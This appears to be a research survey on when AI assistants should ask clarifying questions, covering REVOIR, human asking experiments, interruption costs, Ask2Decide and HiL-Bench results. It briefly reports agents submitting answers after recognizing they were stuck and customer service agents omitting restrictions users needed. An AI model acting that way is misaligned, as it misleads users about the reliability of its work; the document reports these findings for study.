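REVOIR uses 1 minus the largest weight for P(correction). In the first desktop example, this gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, the same as the exact calculation. REVOIR asks its best question if asking has a higher value than acting, and otherwise it acts.

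The shortcut for P(correction) doesn't depend on the answer's content. Suppose two intents are equally likely, and the assistant names the actors in both films. A user with either intent would be satisfied, so the immediate reward is 1. The formula still uses a 50% chance of a correction and adds half the reward for a second answer. The total can reach 1.5, although no conversation can earn more than 1, so the formula overvalues answering without asking first.

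The penalty for a message depends on its length. In the main tests, users could read up to 100 words per message and write up to 50 without penalty. Above those limits, the penalty rises linearly and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. A 75-word reply from the user would add a penalty of 0.5. A one-sentence question adds none, so the formula doesn't account for the interruption itself.

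### Ambiguous questions, with and without corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several recorded intents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. In one version, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could correct an unsatisfactory answer up to five times.

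Comparing REVOIR with two of the baselines shows what the value-of-information rule adds. REIGN is the same agent but maximizes expected information gain instead of expected reward. The entropy threshold uses the same kind of belief and asks until the belief is concentrated enough, with a cut-off tuned on separate questions. When answers were final and GPT-5.4-mini ran all the methods, these two baselines came close to REVOIR in correctness, with REIGN slightly ahead, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could make corrections, REVOIR had the highest correctness of all the methods and needed fewer questions and corrections than either of these baselines.

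The table covers Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model for which exact figures are available. "Short" means a free allowance of 100 words to read and 50 to write, and "long" means 400 and 200. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each step and decides for itself whether to ask a question.

| Method | Questions, final answer | Correctness | Questions, corrections allowed | Questions plus corrections | Correctness |
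|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, short | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, long | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, short | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, long | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

As the theory predicts, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct a wrong guess, about half as many. With the long allowance, the total number of questions and corrections also fell, from 5.6 to 3.9. With the short allowance, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, because there were more corrections than questions avoided. For the other methods in the table, the total always rose.

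The methods differ little in correctness, since even a model that was given the reference answer and paraphrased it scored 0.619, compared with 0.495 for a direct answer with no questions. REVOIR reaches about the same correctness as the other methods with less effort from the user, but it takes more computation. Its short version used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, while ReAct used 2,600.

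Whether even REVOIR's questions are worth asking depends on how much the user minds answering them. With final answers and the short allowance, its two questions raised correctness by 0.042 over a direct answer, or about 0.02 per question. A user who would give up more than 0.02 in correctness to avoid each question is better off with the direct answer.

An assistant can also cover several possible intents in one answer instead of asking or guessing. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every interactive method, including REVOIR. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The grading doesn't penalize long answers that stay on topic, so a list that covers every intent can score well. For a film question, the user may well prefer a short list. But this approach doesn't help in the desktop example, because the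 assistant can't both keep and delete the files.

### Would real users correct the assistant?

A correction can replace a clarifying question only if the user notices the mistake. In a pilot study, people read 89 recorded conversations with a note of what the user had meant, then judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, six of the rejected answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. Some real users would therefore have left with a wrong answer instead of correcting it, which means REVOIR probably overestimates how much corrections will help.

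*Is That Clear?* (2026) found similar evidence in a study with human participants. Participants rated faulty responses only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones (the average rating was about 5.5). Those who had answered clarifying questions reported less need to double-check the result. An assistant that acts first and waits for corrections leaves this checking to the user, and a measure of user effort based on word counts doesn't include it.

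The simulated user may also be too easy for REVOIR to predict. The agent forecasts corrections with the same prompt that the simulated user uses to write them, although the two run on different models. To test a less predictable user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replaced a fifth of the replies with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest correctness with both Llama models when answers were final. When corrections were allowed, its correctness was within 0.004 of REIGN's on the smaller model, and it asked about half as many questions.

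### Making breakfast

The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a text-based simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. An assistant has to make a breakfast, such as an omelet, for a user with hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The score is the share of these preferences that the breakfast satisfies. The user can't correct the result, and each question carries a penalty of only 0.0005, so ADAPT comes close to testing how much an assistant can learn when it can ask almost without penalty.

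REVOIR asks all its questions before it acts. To estimate the reward, the model writes a plan, predicts the state of the kitchen afterward, and checks each possible preference against it. The best version of REVOIR keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences and updates them one by one, instead of trying to guess a user's complete list of preferences.

In the version with in-context examples, the prompt also includes the full preference lists of 12 of the benchmark's 16 users. The results below are for Llama-3.1-70B. "New users" are those whose lists don't appear among the examples or in the training data of the fine-tuned policy, ReflectionDPO.

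| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| ReflectionDPO (fine-tuned) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 to 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2 to 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

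With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for the fine-tuned policy, which asked nearly five times as many questions. The 56% for new users is the fairer figure, because for familiar users the 12 preference lists in the prompt included the user's own, and REVOIR only had to identify it. Without examples, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy by about 7 points and nearly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions.

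The value-of-information rule explains only part of this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version that tracked six complete preference lists instead of 16 separate preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, even though it used the same rule and asked about as many questions. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences can combine in 65,536 ways, so six guesses at a complete list will probably all be wrong somewhere. Putting the 12 example lists in the prompt made up for this crude belief, raising the figure to between 48% and 50%.

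### More reasoning, fewer questions

To test whether a reasoning model can work out for itself when a question is worthwhile, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its correctness improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They interpret this to mean that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether a question would help.

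Programming tasks show a similar pattern. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 tasks, so that a model needed to ask about 1.6 questions per task on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 without extended thinking and 0.24 with it. Thinking raised the share of tasks it solved from 48.8% to 50.0% when no details were missing, but lowered it from 38.2% to 34.3% on the ambiguous versions. Fang and colleagues suggest that thinking mainly helps a model after it has settled on an interpretation.

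*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always answer the same questions without seeking clarification. More private thinking doesn't reliably make agents more open with users in other ways either. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that customer service agents with a private space for thinking sometimes failed to mention restrictions the user needed to know about. Asking well also doesn't seem to require more thinking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training an assistant to clarify cut its internal reasoning by 1,551 tokens per round.

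Older and smaller models have shown the opposite effect. In the study by Madge and colleagues, Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions by default, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when the prompt included a worked example of reasoning. But the worked example ended with a clarifying question, so the model may have copied it.

Asking less can be reasonable when reasoning produces an answer that covers several intents, as Gemini's did, because a question is then less useful. That can't explain Claude's results on the programming tasks, where it asked less and also solved fewer tasks.

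### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR assumes it will act right after the next answer, so, like Dong and colleagues' agent, it can skip a question that is useful only in combination with another. It can reconsider after each reply, but it asks the first question only if that question looks worthwhile by itself.

REVOIR also can't mix questions with physical actions. A cook might open the fridge, find two kinds of milk, and only then ask which one to use. REVOIR has to decide whether to ask about milk before it starts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this puts it at a disadvantage in the kitchen test, since the other methods could ask at any time. To estimate the value of a question partway through a plan, the agent would have to consider what it might discover by itself, and they leave this to future work.

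The choice between questions and corrections matters most when some mistakes are easy to undo and others are permanent, as when an assistant works on someone's files. The tests don't cover this case. When users could make corrections, a wrong answer only meant some extra reading and typing, and when the assistant made breakfast, they couldn't make corrections at all. REVOIR's approximation also assumes that a correction always leads to another full try. To handle both kinds of mistakes, it would need an estimate of how much the user could still correct after each action.

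## When people ask, what it costs them and how well they answer

People also have to choose between asking and acting whenever someone gives them a vague request. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh that choice as decision theory recommends. Their measure is expected regret, which is how far the best available action is expected to fall short of what full information would have allowed. For an action a and possible goals g:

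expected regret(a) = Σ p(g) × [best utility under g − utility of a under g]

For the best action under the current belief, this equals the value of a perfect answer, which was 0.20 in the first desktop example.

Suppose a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can list only the soft drinks, list only the cocktails, list everything, or ask what the customer feels like. In the model, the right short list is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the burden of a long answer. If the less likely category has probability ε, the better short list has an expected regret of ε and the full list has an expected regret of δ. The regret of the bartender's best action is therefore the smaller of the two. If the menu has only four drinks, uncertainty about the customer matters little, because the full list is short and covers both categories.

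### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 125 people chose among these four responses in several everyday scenes. The menu had either four or eight items, and customers either liked both categories equally or almost always wanted one of them. With eight items, uncertainty raised the odds of asking almost fivefold. With four items, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and uncertain participants more often listed everything.

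The model uses an S-shaped curve to turn regret into a probability of asking. At the curve's fitted midpoint, a regret of 0.18, people ask half the time. With the average fitted values, a long menu and an unpredictable customer give a regret of 0.32 and a predicted asking rate of about 62%. A long menu and a predictable customer give 0.17 and about 49%, and a short menu gives 0.11 and about 44% with either customer. The curve is so shallow that people would still ask about a third of the time with no regret, so they follow the rule only loosely.

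The model matched how often people asked, and it fitted much better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the burden of a long answer. It was less accurate for the other responses. When participants had no information about the customer's preference, they tended to list whichever category the scenario had mentioned last, which expected regret doesn't explain.

The second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Mistakes were either minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Tsvilodub and colleagues analyzed responses from 118 of the 120 participants, who rated how likely they were to take each action on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a second option raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but adding a third did not raise it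 further. When mistakes were serious, the rating for asking was 4.5 points higher and the ratings for acting at once were 6.6 points lower.

The theory predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious. In this experiment, though, going from one option to two raised the rating for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and almost as much, 19 points, when they were minor. The good evidence that uncertainty and the penalty interact comes from the menus, where the penalty was a long answer rather than a mistake. Neither experiment varied the penalty for asking. The midpoint of 0.18 could be read as an estimate of that penalty, but the plausible range runs from 0.06 to 0.30.

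### What an interruption costs

Dong and colleagues' agent subtracts the same amount for every question, but research on interruptions at work suggests that a fixed amount leaves out a lot.

For *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German students, answer emails as a company's human resources manager. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes with a question, either about human resources or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. Not counting the interruptions themselves, people took 22.8 minutes to answer 12 emails in the uninterrupted round, and 20.3 and 20.6 minutes in the other two. They made no more errors when interrupted, though they wrote slightly shorter emails when the questions were about human resources. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on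 a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

Questions sped up people's other work in this experiment, so designers who measured a question's cost by how much it slowed that work would have gotten a negative number. Questions on the same topic as the emails were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so an assistant's question isn't necessarily less of a burden when it concerns the user's task.

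Other studies disagree about how interruptions affect people. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (2010) reports the opposite pattern, as its title indicates. *Breaking the Flow* (Ma, Huang and Leach, 2024), a study of 20 programming students, found that the effect depended on the task and on who was interrupting. On-screen requests from someone with authority slowed participants down when they were trying to understand code. Participants reported more stress when someone interrupted them in person, but a wristband that tracked their heart activity indicated less. The same interruption can therefore affect time, reported stress and measured stress differently. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) measured completion time, errors, annoyance and anxiety separately, which avoids assuming that they rise and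 fall together.

Timing also matters. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added unprompted suggestions to a programming tool at three kinds of moments. Fifteen developers used the tool for five days of their normal work.

| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | not reported |
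| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected the AI's edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

These were offers of advice rather than clarifying questions. The suggestions also differed between moments, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Still, the developers were least receptive after rejecting an edit, which is a natural time to ask because a rejection is a sign that the assistant misunderstood.

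A question in a chat usually arrives while the user is waiting for the reply, so it interrupts little. When an agent works alone for an hour, its user is more likely to be busy with something else. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) cites earlier research in which developers spent significant time rebuilding context after each interruption. The same question can therefore be more disruptive in the middle of a task than at the start, which a fixed penalty for asking can't represent.

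### How users react to an assistant's questions

Good questions can take users little effort to answer. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions. This half rated the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7 and the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. They were also more satisfied than the people who got an answer directly (5.3 vs. 4.9 out of 7).

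They then spent less time on the answer, reading it for 55 seconds on average instead of 81. Some of this was a real saving, because they made fewer requests to change things they simply didn't like. But they also accepted 52% of faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. These answers broke explicit requirements, such as a deadline for installing a lock. People accepted 60% of them when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, respect that preference, and still recommend a lock that would arrive too late.

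Asking a question can therefore make users less likely to correct the assistant later, a drawback that the value-of-information rules leave out. An assistant that relies on users to catch its remaining mistakes should treat some of that lost checking as a reason not to ask.

The questions in this study were also better than most, because the researchers generated three candidates for each topic and kept the one they rated most useful. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. When an agent did ask about a missing requirement on an information task, it then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

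### Ask2Decide: which facts are worth asking about

An agent that plans deliveries or nurses' shifts can ask dozens of reasonable questions, most of which won't change the plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures whether agents find the questions that would change it. In each of its 43 planning tasks, the agent gets a short request and outdated records, while an operator knows facts about today that the records lack, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00".

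The operator answers only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent can receive up to 15 messages from the operator. The agent is told that its first plan counts, but it can revise the plan twice if the operator rejects it.

Optimization software computes what each fact is worth. A plan has a loss of 1 if it can't be carried out, and otherwise its loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan. The regret of not knowing a fact is:

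regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Minimax regret is the worst loss that remains possible under the safest plan. Unlike expected regret, it doesn't use probabilities, so an unlikely possibility can affect it as much as a likely one.

In one task, a candy maker's plan depends on ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so not knowing it causes no regret. The price of maltose does change the recipe, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093. In a task about shared rides, the regret from not knowing the 10:00 return time is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 once it knows everything else. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret rises from 0 to 0.141, so an agent that judges each question separately would not ask about it at first.

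Many relevant facts have a "twin", a similar fact that is about another object and doesn't affect the best plan. For example, vehicle 2 might have to be back by 10:40, but knowing this doesn't change which plan is best. An agent that asks without considering the plan should uncover relevant facts and twins about equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan can't be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told every fact | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
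|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 large tasks with exact solutions. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. It could plan well when it had the facts, so most of its loss came from not finding them. Each model ran only once per task, and the uncertainty ranges for relevant facts and twins overlap.

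### Replies that leave out the answer

The operator in those tests was a simulated user that Tang and colleagues had adjusted to reply more like a person. To find out how people reply, they had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out 7% of the time.

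The participants weren't experts in the tasks, but they had the facts in front of them and could check each plan on screen, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their omissions well. The effort of typing may have contributed to them, since the app blocked ordinary pasting. Someone who actually needed the plan might also explain more.

In the previous section's desktop example, asking first was worthwhile only if the penalty for a correction exceeded 0.25, assuming that one correction was enough. If each correction has a 43% chance of leaving out the fact the assistant needs, it takes an average of 1/0.57, or about 1.75, corrections to get it. Asking is then worthwhile once the penalty per correction exceeds 0.14. This estimate is rough because it treats each reply as independent and assumes the assistant learns nothing from "that's wrong". The second assumption fails in the desktop example,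 where only two intents are possible and "that's wrong" is enough to identify the right one.

The omissions did little damage to the final plans in the benchmark. With the same agent, 8% of final plans were unworkable with human operators and 6% with the ordinary simulated user. The agent could revise its plan and ask more questions, so a vague rejection mostly meant more work. The first plans were better with people (33% unworkable, against 48% with the simulated user), perhaps because people mentioned slightly more facts per reply. A simulated user can therefore overstate how informative corrections are without making the whole task look easier.

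Questions are also worth less when users don't always answer them. In Kuo and colleagues' study, developers opened 46% of the offers made after an ambiguous request. If users answered questions at the same rate, the desktop question with a 90%-reliable answer would be worth 0.046 instead of 0.10. It would no longer be worth asking if the burden on the user is still 0.05 when they ignore it.

### Who pays when the assistant guesses

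Averages also hide which users benefit from a question. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model an assistant that can ask about some of a user's preferences and guess the rest from what is typical. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes on n yes-or-no preferences, though each preference has a probability p of differing from the group's. The assistant asks about k preferences and gets B of the others wrong, which gives the user a utility of

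U = n − k − B

Asking a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does, so it is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess other preferences. With ten preferences, two equally large groups and p = 0.1, guessing every preference gets half of them right on average, for a utility of 5. Asking one question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average utility to 7.4.

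Now suppose 90% of users belong to one group. The assistant does best on average by asking nothing and giving everyone what the majority likes. The formula gives these utilities:

| Questions | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Two questions would help each minority user far more than they would burden each majority user, but there are nine times as many majority users. An assistant that maximizes average utility therefore doesn't ask, which saves most people some effort but gets nearly everything wrong for the minority. Minority users would answer just as reliably, so their preferences are no harder to learn.

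Park and colleagues also consider a designer who gives extra weight to badly served users. As that weight grows, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls to zero. In their formula, asking about everything leaves every user with a utility of 0, so asking more questions can't protect the worst-off users.

That result depends on how heavily questions are penalized. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as the ones that person liked, and counted each question as 0.3 wrong guesses. Four questions gave the highest average utility. When they gave more weight to badly served users, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

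In the model, the assistant knows exactly how common each preference is, and a question burdens every user equally. The second assumption is probably wrong, because in the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, two personality measures explained about 14% of the variation in how long people took to finish interrupted work. If users with unusual tastes also find questions the most tiring, extra questions will help them less than the model predicts.

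## HiL-Bench: whether coding agents ask when information is missing

An agent can weigh the value of a question only after it notices that information is missing. Coding agents often have to notice this mid-task, when the code or the database doesn't settle a point that the user took for granted. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Scale AI, which employs the researchers and makes data and tests for AI models, released the benchmark in April 2026.

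HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them changes to real software and half database queries. The researchers started with tasks that leading models could already solve. Trained annotators then put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't say how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions.

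### One task from start to finish

The following example combines several from the paper. A user wants the overall ratings of overcrowded schools in northern California, but the request names counties in the south. The agent can inspect the database, look up the organization's business rules, run queries and question a simulated colleague.

The agent sees the contradiction and asks which region the user means. The colleague replies, the southern one. The agent then opens the database, finds seven columns with similar rating labels, asks which one holds the overall rating, and gets the column's name. It also asks, "How should I use the schools table?" This is too broad, so the colleague replies, "irrelevant question". Nothing in the database or the business rules defines "overcrowded". The agent assumes it means more than 30 students per teacher instead of asking. Its query runs and returns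 a plausible list, but the user's definition was different, so the agent fails the task.

The colleague is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, that has a list of the gaps and their answers. It gives an answer only when a question targets one particular gap. In a check against human labels, it accepted 91% of valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps, and didn't reword any that were rejected, would get all four answers only about 69% of the time.

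Few of the gaps are visible in the request. Claude Opus 4.6 normally found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but 11% when it had the request and the colleague without the database. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions before it starts.

### How Ask-F1 scores the questions

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions on two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

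Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the illustration, two of the three questions were relevant and resolved two of the three gaps, so precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 67%.

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which keeps an agent from raising its score by asking about everything. In the paper's example, a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions are relevant (8% precision), and they resolve four of the gaps (80% recall). Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

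Ask-F1 doesn't measure how much a question burdens the user or how much its answer helps, so it can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks three good questions but overlooks the fourth gap. It has 100% precision and 75% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 86%, but it fails the task. Another agent resolves all four gaps but also asks four irrelevant questions. Its Ask-F1 is only 67%, but it can solve the task. If a solution is worth 1 and each question subtracts 0.05, the first agent ends up at −0.15 and the second at 0.60 if it succeeds. The first agent would then deserve the higher rank only if each question subtracted more than 0.20.

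The score also gives every gap the same weight. This matters little within HiL-Bench, where a single unresolved gap makes the result wrong. In ordinary work, however, a missing detail about who gets administrator rights matters more than one about how a log message looks.

### What happened when models had to ask

The table gives the April 2026 results. A model solves a task if at least one of its three attempts is correct. "Full information" means the request included all the answers.

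| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
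| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about when to ask rather than the ability to do the work. The drop is real, but its size depends heavily on the number of gaps per task. If an agent resolves each of four gaps with a probability of 0.61, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts, and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude solved 39.3% of database tasks, which is close to that. With GPT-5.4's recall of 27% on software tasks, the same calculation gives 1.6%, and the model solved 1.3%. With one gap per task, the same recall would have caused a much smaller drop. The calculation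 fails for GPT-5.4 on database tasks, where it predicts less than 1% but the model solved 17.3%, probably because the model's good questions were clustered in certain tasks.

Recall was below 40% for every model on software tasks. HiL-Bench suggests that models know common engineering practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual solution, while an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognize as a gap.

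### Different ways of failing

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task and proceeded on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience" even though the business rules it was given stated that the column did not exist. In another, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Giving these models a way to ask questions changed their failures very little.

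Gemini noticed more of the missing information but asked about it vaguely. On database tasks it asked 6.6 questions each, and nearly two thirds of them failed to pin down anything that was missing. Without the colleague, its most common failure in using its tools was never taking the decisive step, such as running the query, but once it could ask, it usually took that step and got the details wrong.

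Claude asked about 4.6 questions per task and often explored at length without running the final query. Scale AI's summary, *HiL-Bench*, reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures" the model recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. That category covers attempts in which a model pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and it contained only 20 of Claude's failures on database tasks. The 45% figure comes from attempts in which Claude could not ask questions. When it could, the figure was 40%, or eight of 20 cases, which is weak evidence that the model generally behaves this way.

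### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a reward. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind.

The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or asked about a gap it had already resolved. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. The agent in the school illustration would get 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.67 = 1.17, and an agent that asked nothing would get 0. Other training schemes reward a question for the information it brings, but this one requires only the list of gaps and doesn't depend on whether the model solved the task.

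The two amounts imply a rule for when to ask. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55 in total, and a miss loses 0.1. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. This low threshold favors asking, and it stays the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous.

On database tasks, training on similar tasks raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. With 30 test tasks, this means about four more database tasks and two more software tasks were solved. Training on the other kind of task also helped, but less, raising Ask-F1 to about 30% on database tasks and about 12% on software tasks.

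The researchers take this transfer as evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve on its own. Precision rose along with recall, so the model didn't simply ask more questions. But both kinds of task used the same simulated colleague and always contained at least three gaps. A model that learned to assume every task has gaps and look for them would also have improved on both. The experiment doesn't show how the trained model would behave on a complete request.

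### Late-2026 models and commercial tools

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 62.0%. The scores appear to be the share of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. They differ from those in the April paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 24% over both kinds of task, compared with 38.3% on the leaderboard. But the leaderboard alone shows large progress since the spring, as GPT-5.4 had only 9.7% on it.

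The best models now solve about as many tasks by asking for missing information as the April models did when given all of it. These scores measure only solved tasks, so they don't show how many needless questions the new models ask.

They also come from a setup that encourages questions. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out itself. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools in May 2026. With its normal settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Some of the tools discourage or block questions once the agent has begun to write code.

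Trinh and colleagues then told the agents that they "MUST ask" or they would fail, and forbade them to infer answers from the existing code. Codex went from asking 0.5 questions to 4.7 and solved 53% of the tasks. Claude Code asked only roughly one more question and solved 12%, which rose to 15% with the best instructions they tried. The warning was accurate, because nobody can solve these tasks without asking. In ordinary work, the same instructions would lead agents to ask questions they could have answered by reading the code.

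Two other tests of late-2026 models suggest that they still struggle to ask questions when the setup gives them less help. In *SWE-CoWork*, a benchmark from November 2026, an agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, of whom six on average hold the requirements it needs. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed almost two thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 tasks. The agents also had to reconcile contradictions, test their code and write a handover note, so missed questions may explain only part of the low completion rate.

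In *PersonaCUABench*, from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of the runs that involved finding information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Here too, how often agents asked depended heavily on what the user said about asking. On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents asked in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

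### Omissions that matter and omissions that don't

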